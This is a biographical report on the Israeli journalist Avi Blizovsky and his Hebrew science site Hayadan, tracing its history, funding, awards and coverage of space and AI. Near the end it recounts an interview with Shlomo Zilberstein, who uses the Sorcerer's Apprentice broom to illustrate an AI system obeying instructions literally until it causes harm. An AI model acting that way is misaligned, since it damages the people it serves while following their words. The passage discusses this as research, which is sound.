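# Avi Blizovsky and the Hebrew science site Hayadan

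## From local reporting to the founding of Hayadan, 1983 to 2002

Avi Blizovsky is an Israeli science and technology journalist. In 1997 he founded Hayadan, a Hebrew science news site that he still edits. The site carries daily news on space and astronomy, the environment, computing, biology and medicine, and some history. For most of its existence Blizovsky has run it alongside other jobs, first as a reporter for the daily newspaper Haaretz and then in the computing trade press.

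Hayadan is Hebrew for a person who knows a great deal. Blizovsky and Tal Inbar, of Israel's Fisher Institute for Air and Space Strategic Studies, translate the name as "The Erudite Person" in their 2015 conference abstract, *Advocating science and space*. Other versions appear on the site's English pages, where machine translation turns the name into "Hidan", "the knowledge site" or even "the scientist". Blizovsky's first name, Avi, is also Hebrew for "my father", and it is mistranslated that way in reader comments congratulating him on a certificate in 2009, under Hayadan's report of the ceremony.

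### Haifa, the Technion and Haaretz

The outline of his career comes from a short biography on the about page of Hayadan, which he runs. The biography is selective (its list of jobs includes the phrase "among other things"), and it is this report's only source for his employment before 1997.

According to that biography, Blizovsky has worked as a journalist since 1983. During the 1980s he was the environmental correspondent of a local newspaper in Haifa, a port city in northern Israel with oil refineries and other heavy industry on its bay. The English text calls his employer the "Haifa department store newspaper". This is probably *Kolbo*, a Haifa local weekly whose title is the ordinary Hebrew word for a department store, and translation software probably translated the name. The identification rests on the wording alone.

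Blizovsky then took a degree in economics and management at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, and graduated in 1993, ten years after he started in journalism. The biography gives no end date for the Haifa job and no start date for the degree, so it is unclear whether he studied while reporting or stopped reporting to study.

Blizovsky had a degree in economics from a university best known for engineering, and from 1994 to 2000 he was the technology and science correspondent for the economic section of Haaretz, now called TheMarker. The Forward's *Israeli Newspaper Brawl Moving to the Internet* describes Haaretz in that period as "a left-leaning intellectual broadsheet", Yedioth Ahronoth as centrist and the most widely read of the three big Hebrew dailies, and Maariv as a right-leaning tabloid. At Haaretz he covered science and technology together as part of the business news,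 and he later continued to combine the two subjects through a science site and computing magazines.

### A science site on the side

Hayadan began in 1997, three years into Blizovsky's job at Haaretz. The about page and the 2015 abstract both give that year. The judges of an online journalism prize also gave it in 2012, in reasons reprinted on Hayadan's awards page, but they presumably got the date from Blizovsky.

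The certificate that Blizovsky received in December 2009 appears to contradict the 1997 founding date. It refers, in English, to a site "which has not yet celebrated a decade of its existence", which would put the founding at the very end of 1999 or later. The likelier explanation is another slip in translation. The Hebrew idiom *lo mikvar* means "not long ago" but opens with the word for "not", so software could easily have turned "not long ago celebrated" into "has not yet celebrated". The Hebrew reading would fit a site founded in 1997, which was twelve years old when the certificate was awarded. Since the other statements all support 1997, that is the date to keep.

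Blizovsky's reasons for starting his own science site while covering science for a national newspaper have to be inferred. The best clue is a letter he wrote in December 2002 to the regulator of Israel's commercial television, asking for compulsory science programmes. He complained that news of Israeli research appeared in Haaretz at best, if at all, and did not reach the general public. He had left the paper two years earlier, so he knew its limits from inside. But he wrote the letter to persuade, five years after founding the site, and he may have had simpler reasons in 1997, when the web was new and a technology reporter could be expected to try it out.

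By 2002 the site's files were on a server belonging to IOL (Israel Online), a portal that offered news, chat and other services from a single front page, meant to be where people started whenever they went online. *Elections Catapult Israeli Internet Status*, a news report from the week after the 1999 Israeli election, lists IOL among the country's most popular portals. During the campaign, IOL held online chat sessions with three candidates for prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Ehud Barak and Yitzhak Mordechai.

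It is unclear when Hayadan moved to IOL or on what terms. The connection may have been Blizovsky's employer, Haaretz. A May 2002 survey of Israeli internet use, reported in Globes' *Walla! still Israel's most popular Internet site*, lists IOL among the sites connected to the Haaretz group, together with the newspaper's own site, TheMarker and the larger portal Walla. Blizovsky might well have found server space through the group in the late 1990s, but no source establishes that he did.

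### The end of IOL

In 2002 the host merged with another general portal, and the same survey helps to explain why. Walla's weekly reach rose from 45.2% to 47.7% in the six months to May 2002, while IOL lost ground, and the Haaretz group had ties to both.

Blizovsky told his side of this twelve years later, in Hayadan's review of its most-read articles of 2014. He recalled that Erez Philosoph (the translation's spelling), then a vice president at Walla, told him Walla did not want "heavy materials" and said, "take your files before we run over the server". The Hebrew verb for "run over" also means "overwrite", so Philosoph surely meant that Walla was about to reuse the server and any files left on it would be lost.

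Only Blizovsky tells this story, and he uses it to argue that media managers underestimate the public, adding that thousands of people had since read the "heavy" pieces. He was quoting from memory twelve years later to support that argument, so the wording may have become sharper. An anonymous reader who commented under the article lent the story some support, recalling that the same executive shut down "IOL Communities", the portal's section for material written by its users, in the same year. An unsigned comment on Blizovsky's own site is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a merged company closing services it had inherited.

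An interview from about that time gives some idea of what "heavy" could mean. In *A scary new world*, Anat Balint questions Leon Kass, the philosopher and physician whom President George W. Bush had chosen to chair his advisory council on bioethics. The interview runs to several thousand words, and its references to recent events place the conversation in the spring of 2002. Balint stops to explain how cloning works. A technician removes the nucleus from a woman's egg cell, inserts the genetic material of an ordinary adult cell, and uses an electric current to start the egg dividing. She then distinguishes cloning meant to produce a child from cloning meant to produce stem cells, the unspecialised cells from which researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue.

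Kass wanted a ban on both. When Balint challenges him, he gives three reasons. Adults have stem cells too, which might serve the same purpose with fewer moral problems. Laboratories that clone embryos for research will make it much easier for somebody to implant one. And creating an embryo only to use it treats human life as a natural resource. Balint replies that he also opposed in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s and that those fears now look mistaken. "Maybe. But what if I'm not wrong?" Kass answers. The article then presents the opposing view of the chairman of the bioethics committee of Israel's Academy of Sciences, who supported cloning for medical research and saw nothing wrong in principle with using it in the future to have children.

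The article shows that the early site included writing by people other than Blizovsky and that its science news extended to politics, religion and ethics. But one article is a small sample, and Hayadan may have posted it some time after the interview. A portal competing for weekly visitors might understandably not have wanted such an article.

The site survived the eviction, and Blizovsky's letter of December 2002 gives its address on its own domain, which it still uses. Balint's interview also carries an address on that domain, for a single page with a short, made-up file name typical of web pages built one at a time. These addresses do not show whether Hayadan had the domain before the break with IOL, because the owner of a domain can move it from one company's server to another without readers noticing.

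### Who paid, and what he lived on

Blizovsky signed that letter as a writer for the Hebrew popular science magazine Galileo, deputy editor of the computing trade title InformationWeek, and editor "(voluntarily)" of Hayadan. The word "voluntarily" is the most direct evidence about money in the site's early years. Five years after founding Hayadan, Blizovsky was working on it without pay. The site was not his living, though the signature does not rule out a little advertising income that went back into it. He has left no record of what the server cost or whether IOL charged him anything. A later Hayadan page for advertisers lists him as its "owner and editor", so he owned the site and, it seems, paid for it himself.

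He earned his living in the trade press. According to the about page, after Haaretz he spent twenty years in various positions at People and Computers, an Israeli media group that covers the computing industry. If he started in 2000, he stayed until about 2020. The biography omits InformationWeek, and the 2002 signature omits People and Computers. The simplest explanation is that the magazine belonged to the group and deputy editor was one of his "various positions", but neither document confirms this.

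It is less clear when Blizovsky began editing Chiportal, a site about the chip industry in Israel and abroad. According to the about page, he has been its editor since 1999, but he did not leave Haaretz until 2000. If both dates are right, he was reporting for a national daily, editing a semiconductor trade site and running Hayadan in the same year. This is possible, since he had already run Hayadan alongside his newspaper job for two years, and a technology correspondent would have known the chip companies from his ordinary work. But the biography was written decades later, and its date may be a year off. Chiportal is also missing from his 2002 signature, although he was writing to a television regulator about science programmes and had little reason to mention semiconductors. The biography describes him as the founder of Hayadan but only as the editor of Chiportal, and it doesn't include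 who started the chip site or paid for it.

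## Running and expanding Hayadan, 2003 to 2026

At the end of 2002 Blizovsky was running Hayadan unpaid, alongside a job in the trade press. The site has since gained a small staff, but he is still central to it. Its current about page lists him as editor, along with a business development manager, a systems developer who also writes on space and technology, five other "prominent writers" and a translator. Four of the writers hold doctorates. They cover the environment, chemistry and nanotechnology, history, and futurism (forecasting how technology may change society). According to a certificate Blizovsky received in 2009, dozens of researchers wrote regularly for the site, so either the list is incomplete or the number has fallen.

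### News, papers and translations

Blizovsky still reports as well as edits. On 13 November 2026 he published two articles within three hours. The first, *Not Only Water*, covers a paper in *Nature* on prehistoric settlement in deserts. Researchers on a 1,500-kilometre expedition through the Empty Quarter of Arabia found ancient lakes but no stone tools. They concluded that people could not live permanently in the interior without suitable stone, even where they had water. The second, *Salt-Loving Microorganism Grows in Mars-Like Conditions*, describes how researchers at the University of Florida grew a microbe for 160 days in a thin carbon dioxide atmosphere and a solution seven times as salty as seawater. It multiplied when they gave it nitrate or perchlorate. Blizovsky notes in his summary that this does not prove there is life on Mars.

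Both articles fit the policy on the about page, which is to base content on peer-reviewed papers and to be scientifically accurate even where that displeases climate change deniers or promoters of conspiracy theories. The policy may be newer than the practice, since it isn't on Hayadan's earlier English about page, from about May 2024. It also can't apply to everything on the site, because interviews and some news articles aren't based on journal papers. On 24 November 2026, for example, Blizovsky previewed the next day's flight of a Pakistani astronaut in *China to Launch a Foreign Citizen to Its Space Station for the First Time*, and gave the lift-off time in Israel time. Published findings can also be wrong. Hayadan's list of its most-read articles of 2014 includes a report of the "first direct evidence" of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang, with a note that the evidence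 turned out to be wrong.

Ynet, the Yedioth Ahronoth group's general news site, carries Hayadan's articles in its science channel, although Hayadan's about page presents reliance on peer-reviewed work as something general news sites do not offer. The arrangement began no later than 2009, since that year's certificate praises it for bringing science news to people who do not already look for it. The current about page still lists the arrangement. Blizovsky has not published the terms, so it is unclear whether Ynet pays him.

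Under Hayadan's report of the 2009 certificate, one reader complained that the site offered only translations of other people's articles, "and that too with errors", and saw no reason for a prize. The reply is unsigned but evidently Blizovsky's. He wrote that work done in real time always produces errors, and that he would fix any that readers pointed out. He added that people who knew English could scoff at translations, but they were a minority, and most Israelis depended on local media that gave them reality shows and card reading in prime time.

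This is a good defence of translating, but it doesn't establish how much of the site was original. The complaint was certainly exaggerated, since Blizovsky wrote his own columns, interviewed scientists visiting Israel, and later reported from abroad. But translation was a substantial part of the work. Three of the nine prominent writers listed on the May 2024 about page are translators.

### Opinion and readers' comments

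Blizovsky also writes opinion pieces and labels them as such. One of his series seems to take its name from Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World*, a defence of scientific thinking against superstition. *A country haunted by demons*, a May 2013 column in the series, opens with a notice that it is opinion and that readers need not read it. The notice also says that the column does not come at the expense of science updates, and that readers can check this against the previous week's output. One of the most-read articles of 2014, about a debate on evolution, has the word "Opinion" at the start of its headline.

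In the 2013 column, Blizovsky attacked the unanimous election of Moshe Gafni, an ultra-Orthodox politician, as chairman of the science and technology committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He quoted the committee's announcement, in which Gafni complained of years of cuts to research budgets and a colleague welcomed his experience as chairman of the finance committee. Blizovsky objected that Gafni insisted ultra-Orthodox pupils should not have to study the core curriculum, and that his party had warned voters their children would be made to learn Euclid in place of religious texts. He expected Gafni to ignore the disappearance of evolution from state schools and the emigration of scientists. He also wondered, without giving evidence, whether Gafni might offer universities funding in return for avoiding research that offended religion.

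The other half of the column criticises the physicist Stephen Hawking for withdrawing from a conference in Israel in support of an academic boycott. Blizovsky claims, without citing a source, that hostile Iranian and Islamic groups finance and direct the boycott. The claim would not pass the site's own test for research news, though the column has a notice at the top saying that it is not that kind of article.

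Readers argued back in the comments. One pointed out under the column that Gafni was not "right wing" in any sense. The site appears to have published comments without checking them first. In a 2009 exchange with a reader he had blocked, a moderator, apparently Blizovsky, contrasted this with Ynet, where staff approved every comment. He said he had blocked the reader for his behaviour towards others. Apparently the same reader had called the block an attempt to promote the editor's own views.

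### Advertisers and partners

Hayadan is free to read, and its page for advertisers, from about 2014, shows how Blizovsky hoped to fund it. He offered banners, buttons and targeted placements to organisations with a conference or course to fill. He also sought long-term sponsors among universities, voluntary organisations and financial companies, so that the site could concentrate on updating the news. The page describes an audience with high incomes and a very high level of education. It also presents sponsorship as a public service that would help to raise "the next generation of Nobel laureates and not just Big Brother laureates" and keep science free for the students and teachers who arrived every day from Wikipedia and school websites.

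Advertising was hard to sell. In his review of 2014, Blizovsky recalled the manager of a large advertising agency telling him that "Science is a niche", and complained that the manager did not send him advertisements suited to a niche either. Blizovsky has published no figures for income or costs.

The about page also mentions collaborations with research institutions, universities, museums and associations, but doesn't name them. Such organizations are among the site's main subjects. On 30 October 2026, for example, Blizovsky published *A Molecular Archimedes Screw*, which reported experiments at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science on a spiral molecule that rotates when a current passes through it and then conducts up to 100 times better. It is unclear whether the institute is a partner. Neither the about page nor the advertising page gives a rule for covering partners or institutions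 that pay for sponsorship.

### Readers, articles and languages

Blizovsky's traffic figures roughly agree. He reported 3.5 million views for 2014, an average of about 292,000 a month. In the 2015 abstract, he and Inbar reported 350,000 to 400,000 a month, which is 20% to 37% more. The abstract's other figures are consistent with that range. Its 10,000 to 15,000 views a day come to between 300,000 and 450,000 a month, and its roughly 150,000 unique users would each be opening two or three pages. Traffic may have grown between the two counts, or the abstract may describe a good recent month rather than a yearly average. Both sets of figures come from the site's owner, who gives no comparable figures for the 2020s.

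The article counts are also consistent. The abstract's total of over 17,500 articles by 2015 averages a little under a thousand a year since 1997, and Blizovsky put the 2014 output at about a thousand. The current about page, which dates from 2024 or later, gives a total of over 25,000. That would mean a slightly slower pace since 2015, unless the actual total is well above 25,000.

Five of Hayadan's twenty most-read articles in 2014 were from earlier years, including the second most-read, a rebuttal of internet scares about milk. The most-read was a biography of the Italian mathematician Maria Gaetana Agnesi. The English text gives its total as "nearly 55 hits", presumably missing the word "thousand".

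The advertising page calls Hayadan the largest and most popular science website in Israel. *Mr. Ettay Nevo*, a speaker's biography published by Tel Aviv University on a conference website, calls a competitor, the Davidson Institute's site, "the largest science website in Hebrew". Nevo edits that site, and the Davidson Institute is the educational arm of the Weizmann Institute. Neither claim comes with a measure of size.

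The claims may date from different years. Nevo worked in public radio until 2015, and Hayadan's report of the Davidson launch describes him as a former radio editor, so the launch probably came after Blizovsky wrote his advertising page. About 50 scientists, writers and editors took part in the new site, far more than Hayadan has ever listed. Hayadan had many thousands of articles in its archive by then, so it could have had more articles than the new site but a smaller staff. On its current about page, Hayadan describes itself as "leading" and no longer as "largest".

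Hayadan took longer to expand into other languages. In a comment under the 2013 column, the editor wrote that there was an English site with material from Israeli universities, but nobody maintained it because he was busy with the Hebrew one. He asked for help translating his columns and interviews. According to the about page, the site's contents have been available in English and Arabic since 2024, and the Arabic edition is called Al-Aleem.

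The English edition is a machine translation that people correct, though not thoroughly. The May 2024 about page gives both the founding year and the number of articles as "XNUMX", a placeholder the software left in place of a number. This is a weakness for a site that promises accuracy, because a reader who knows only English can't tell an error in the reporting from one in the translation.

### Reporting on space

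Space is one of Hayadan's main subjects, and the abstract highlights two missions that Blizovsky covered himself. The first was STS-107, the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, including Ilan Ramon, the first Israeli in space. The abstract does not mention where Blizovsky reported from.

His coverage of the Philae landing is better documented. Philae was a small lander that the European Space Agency's (ESA) Rosetta spacecraft carried to a comet. On 12 November 2014, Blizovsky was at the agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, during the probe's seven-hour descent. According to ESA's *Touchdown! Rosetta’s Philae probe lands on comet* (2014), the signal confirming the landing reached Earth at 16:03 GMT (18:03 in Israel). Hayadan's *We are on the comet*, a live report from Darmstadt, has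 an entry timed at 18:10.

An hour later, at 19:15, the report quoted a mission official as saying that some or all of the lander's anchors had failed to grip the ground and that its data were arriving with interruptions. Hayadan's readers learned of the landing within minutes and of the first problems the same evening, in Hebrew, from a reporter on the spot.

Blizovsky continued to cover Rosetta and its lander, Philae. Hayadan's *Interviews for "Hidan"*, a page of articles based on the site's own interviews, includes four on the mission, from the eve of the landing to Philae's first signal after seven months of silence. One includes his photograph of a model of Philae on the stage at Darmstadt.

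### The campaign for science on television

Blizovsky wanted television to bring science to people who would never visit a science site. In 2002 he wrote to the regulator, the Second Authority for Television and Radio, which had invited the public to comment on what broadcasters should have to show. The companies that ran Channel 2 had to give time to news, drama and Israel's heritage, among other things, but not to science. Blizovsky asked the Authority to make them include two hours of science a month in their documentary programming, part of it on local research. He also wanted news companies to hire a scientific adviser and broadcasters to show fewer programmes on mysticism, or none.

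He mainly argued that television either ignored scientists or showed them as mad eccentrics, which made the public hostile to science and let the government cut the budgets for research and science teaching without much resistance. The next generation, he said, would then produce fewer scientists. He added that viewers needed science to judge public questions. The debate over human cloning, for example, was more emotional than factual because people had heard little about the subject beforehand.

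The letter contains no evidence that television caused the cuts, and governments also cut spending on popular things. The argument about public questions is stronger because it does not depend on whether more science programmes would produce more scientists. Blizovsky told broadcasters who feared for their ratings that this fear was a superstition and that the BBC managed to discuss science clearly. But the BBC gets most of its money from a licence fee, while the Israeli channels relied on advertising, so the comparison did not fully answer their concern.

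Seven years later he took the case to the Knesset's Economics Committee, which was discussing a change from broadcasting concessions to licences. He published his submission on Hayadan as *The public is dumb because there are those who care about dumbing it down* (2009). The subtitle dates the meeting to 19 October 2008, but the text gives 12 October 2009. The year must be 2009, because Blizovsky mentions that week's Nobel Prize in Physics for fibre optics and digital camera sensors, which was the 2009 prize. He also names Ofir Akunis as chairman, and the Knesset's minutes of 23 November 2009 show Akunis chairing the committee in a debate on a television bill. Blizovsky could have appeared on either 12 or 19 October.

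By then he no longer specified a number of hours. He asked only for a minimum of good-quality science programmes, and for a scientific editor at every channel to examine its plans for buying and making them. He now wanted mysticism banned only during children's viewing hours. He also objected to false balance, arguing that news programmes should not have to present a doctor who favoured swine flu vaccination and a homeopath who opposed all vaccines as equal sides.

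The article drew 274 comments, and some readers disagreed with him. Blizovsky had complained that the satellite company Yes dropped a Discovery science channel, and one reader replied that it did so because few people wanted the channel. Another thought it dictatorial to forbid subjects that didn't call for violence or harm. At the end of 2014, Blizovsky wrote that science still appeared only "here and there" on the general channels.

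### Two awards

In December 2009, two months after the Knesset hearing, Blizovsky received a certificate of appreciation at Israel's second conference on science communication. The chief executive of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities signed it, as did the science reporter of Yedioth Ahronoth and the conference's organising committee. The judges called Hayadan the leading Hebrew site in its field and cited its founder as proof that "the determination of one person can change the menu" for Hebrew readers online. The other two recipients were the editor of a children's science magazine and an organiser of science events at the British Council.

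The about page now describes this as a "Lifetime Achievement Award", but nothing in the certificate's text supports that. The certificate was given for a contribution to popular science, and Hayadan's own awards page calls it a certificate of appreciation. The "Lifetime Achievement" name may be another result of translation, but it appears in both English versions of the about page.

The second award was for journalism. In November 2012, at a media conference in Eilat, the Tel Aviv Journalists' Association and Google gave Blizovsky and the political blogger Tal Schneider their prize for an outstanding online news project. The judges described Hayadan as a news site covering science, space, the environment and nanotechnology, and wrote that Israel's scientific establishment thought highly of it. Blizovsky mentions that he shared the prize on the awards page but not on the about page.

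## How Hayadan came to cover artificial intelligence

The judges of Blizovsky's 2012 journalism prize did not mention artificial intelligence (AI) in their description of Hayadan, although the site already had at least one article on it. AI still has no main section of its own. The site menu above an AI interview that Blizovsky published in November 2026 lists AI under robotics, within the "computing and robotics" part of "computing and technology".

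Many of the articles on Hayadan's robotics pages have little to do with robots. In 2021 they included a report on software that predicts a year ahead how much milk each cow will give, and another on an Israeli chip start-up. Perhaps robots were the most familiar kind of AI when Blizovsky drew up the menu, and he never moved the category.

### The earliest articles

The oldest known article on AI at Hayadan is Zvi Yanai's essay *There is no one to unplug the computer* (2000), in which he asked whether a computer could ever understand anything. He started with flight, noting that Leonardo da Vinci wanted people to fly by flapping wings like a bird, while the Wright brothers succeeded by using an engine to turn a propeller. Yanai thought chess computers had taken a similar shortcut. In 1989 the champion Garry Kasparov said that no computer would beat a master that century, because chess needed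 fantasy and intuition. In 1997 he lost to a machine that had neither and played by checking vast numbers of positions.

Yanai still doubted that more computing power would produce understanding. A child learns from experience that a string can pull a toy but not push it, whereas a computer has no senses or experiences to learn from. He wrote that, to a computer, an order to start a nuclear war differs from an order to turn on the lawn sprinklers only in the arrangement of its signals. He also thought people had become too dependent on the internet to count on being able to unplug it. He was less cautious about hardware and expected supercomputers to match the power of the human brain by 2010, a prediction that one reader called ridiculous in a comment posted with half a year left.

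The essay's date, 2 August 2000, is probably the date it appeared in Haaretz. A note at the end credits the newspaper and mentions Hayadan's break with IOL at the end of 2002, so the note must be later than that. Blizovsky could have put the essay on his site at any time before the reader's comment, which seems to be from 2009, so the essay is weak evidence that he was following AI himself in 2000.

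Blizovsky's own work in the area is easier to date from the 2010s. Hayadan's general robotics category has an article he signed on 10 August 2014. The earliest AI article that is clearly his is an interview with Carmel Domshlak, a Technion researcher who studies systems that help people make decisions. The interview is undated, but its web address contains digits that fit 21 November 2017. It links to six other AI articles, including "Does artificial intelligence endanger humanity?", so the subject was not new to the site. It is unclear when the AI category opened or whether it has ever included Yanai's essay.

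### Two likely routes

Blizovsky has not explained why he took up AI. He most likely came to it through his jobs in the computing and chip trade press, and the best evidence is the Domshlak interview. The initials "AB" follow a note in the text that no computer had yet passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Domshlak also used his interviewer as an example, saying that a machine that knows Avi writes for People and Computers, and that People and Computers is a news organisation, should be able to work out that Avi is a journalist. Domshlak evidently knew him as a reporter for that group, and Blizovsky may have done the interview for it first.

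Most of the interview is about how AI research changed. Until the late 1980s, Domshlak said, researchers wrote a separate program for each problem, such as playing checkers or recognising fruit. He complained that this research could never fail, because whenever a program went wrong, researchers concluded that it needed more knowledge. They later turned to methods that could handle whole families of problems, such as strategy games. He was also unhappy that the public seemed to expect AI either to kill everyone soon or to solve everything.

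Blizovsky also found AI stories in the chip industry. On 11 November 2021 Hayadan published his report that the Israeli start-up NeuReality had joined IBM's centre for AI hardware. In March 2022 he interviewed Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, about engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba who had made AI applications run a thousand times faster on chips built with old technology. Or-Bach explained that they did this by placing the memory chip directly on the processor. In May 2022, according to Hayadan, Blizovsky interviewed a University of Michigan engineer who had spoken at an Israeli chip conference about a chip for smart devices. He probably came across all of these stories as editor of Chiportal.

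Hayadan probably also came to cover AI through Roey Tzezana, whom it lists as its futurism writer. His AI articles are mostly about how people will live with the technology. In April 2021 he wrote about a survey in which roughly a quarter of Europeans said they would like AI to replace their politicians. In July 2022 he covered chatbots that said they were conscious, and a Google employee who had taken one of them seriously. In April 2023, in Hayadan's AI category, he asked whether ChatGPT would replace programmers.

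Tzezana widened Hayadan's AI coverage, but Blizovsky wrote more of it. Of the 25 articles that Hayadan tagged as AI between June 2021 and September 2022, Blizovsky signed twelve and Tzezana five. It is unclear from the dates which of them started first. Tzezana's earliest dated article under the AI tag is from December 2018, a year after the Domshlak interview, but he may have written about AI before then.

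By 2022, AI was an ordinary subject for an editor who covered technology. That year's articles in Hayadan's *Comprehensive coverage* include one on an Israeli government plan for AI costing about 2 billion shekels and one on a comic book illustrated entirely by the image generator Midjourney.

### The articles he signs

Some of Blizovsky's AI articles are business news. On 7 March 2024 Hayadan published his report that OurCrowd, an Israeli venture capital fund, had invested $386 million in 81 AI companies, an average of just under $5 million each. The fund had made eight "exits", in which it sold its stake or the company went public. Blizovsky calls OurCrowd Israel's most active investor in AI and cites a ranking by the data company PitchBook that places it among the world's 15 most active venture funds in AI deals since 2012, though the ranking doesn't measure how much money the funds made.

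Other articles cover research, often from Israeli universities. A Hayadan list of Blizovsky's articles from July 2026 includes one on BetaDescribe, a system from the Technion and Tel Aviv University. BetaDescribe takes a protein's amino acid sequence and describes in words what the protein does and where other molecules might bind to it. Another article is about Hebrew University researchers who used AI to build a "computational twin" of a single human nerve cell. They needed a deep neural network, one with many layers, to imitate the cell.

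He also reports what people in the industry say. In June 2023 Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke at Tel Aviv University. According to Blizovsky's report in Hayadan, Sutskever suggested that academics, who could not match the industry's computing power or engineering, study the ethical questions and how to measure AI's performance better. That September Blizovsky covered a talk by Aya Soffer, head of IBM's research laboratory in Israel, to a club of high-tech managers. As Hayadan quotes her, she warned of bias in AI models and of fake news, and wanted consumers to learn to use AI critically.

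Blizovsky's longer interviews leave more room for argument. On 14 October 2026 he published a conversation with Moshe Vardi, an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University in Houston. They met to discuss fake scientific academies, which Vardi had helped to expose, and went on to discuss AI. Vardi expects AI to change the world far more than the internet did, but fears that companies are investing much more than they can earn back. He sees no contradiction, because the internet went on to change commerce and daily life after the dot-com bubble burst. He said he was no business expert and relied partly on the financial press. He also called people "the complicated part" and described Americans of both political camps resisting data centres near their homes.

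### The interview with Shlomo Zilberstein

Six weeks later, on 26 November, Blizovsky published an interview with Shlomo Zilberstein, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Zilberstein works on automated planning, systems in which several AI agents act together and, more recently, fitting AI to people's needs and abilities. They had spoken on 25 October at a Bar-Ilan University conference attended mainly by Israeli researchers who work abroad.

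Zilberstein's subject was alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend, which can differ from what they literally ask for. The headline quotes him as saying that fully aligned AI "is a fantasy". The Hebrew word for fantasy is also the Hebrew title of Disney's *Fantasia*, the source of his main example. In the film's "Sorcerer's Apprentice" sequence, the apprentice orders a broom to carry buckets of water. The broom continues until the house floods, and when he tries to break it, it splits into smaller brooms that keep carrying water. Zilberstein compared this to alignment: "Faithful obedience to instructions won't necessarily give you what you want."

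The broom does exactly as it was told, but the apprentice never said when to stop, because that would have been obvious to a person. A more careful order might have saved the house, but nobody can list everything they take for granted, and an AI system may meet situations its designers never thought of. Zilberstein also made the broader point that people cannot count on an AI system's goals to match their own exactly, a problem that better instructions alone would not fix.

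Zilberstein advises planning for what happens when alignment fails. The apprentice, for example, would have learned how to stop the broom before he started it. The advice is useful even to someone more hopeful than Zilberstein, since an engineer can prepare for a failure without knowing how likely it is. His claim is also more modest than the headline may sound. He denies that alignment can be complete, but the article describes it as a continuing process, which leaves room for improvement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further that autumn in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

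### AI beside his other subjects

Blizovsky writes much of Hayadan's AI coverage, though it makes up a small part of his writing. From the end of January to early June 2023, the first months after ChatGPT became popular, he signed 16 of the 25 articles in Hayadan's AI category. A few were only loosely about AI, such as one on IBM giving scientists access to quantum computers.

On 28 July 2026, Hayadan's list of Blizovsky's latest articles contained 49, apparently from about a month. Five were mainly about AI, the same number as on climate, while about 16 were about space and astronomy. Two were about archaeology, one on Egyptian princesses who were probably archers and the other on the origins of the Dead Sea Scrolls. Seven more belonged to a series on the history of American science.

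AI took up less of his time in early 2024. The OurCrowd report is the only AI story among the 25 articles that Hayadan lists from 10 February to 8 March, and none of the 25 it lists from 27 March to 2 May appears to be mainly about AI. The share seems to have risen since then from about one article in fifty to one in ten. But each list covers only a few weeks, and a single event can fill a good part of one. Several of the articles in the second list are about April's solar eclipse, including one from Waco, Texas.

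### His own view

Blizovsky labels his opinion columns, and none of these AI articles has that label, so his own position on AI is not on record. He quoted Zilberstein in a headline and reported OurCrowd's investments, but that doesn't mean he agrees with Zilberstein or would invest in the fund.

It would be misleading to treat the coverage as Blizovsky's opinion, because the site published conflicting views in the spring of 2023. On 31 March, in Hayadan's AI category, he reported on an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 31 May he reported that Altman had joined other prominent figures in a letter calling for caution. Four days later the site published an article from The Conversation, which carries writing by academics, in which a British AI researcher argued that none of the proposed disasters included a specific route to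 human extinction.

In the Vardi interview, after Vardi warns of a bubble, Blizovsky adds that this is Vardi's forecast and that nobody can know in advance when it will come true or how large the damage will be. His choice of interviewees suggests an interest in researchers who question the industry's promises, but it does not show that he shares their conclusions.

He is at least willing to use the technology. Hayadan's English edition is machine-translated, and one of the July 2026 articles on American science has an illustration that the site credits to itself "using artificial intelligence".
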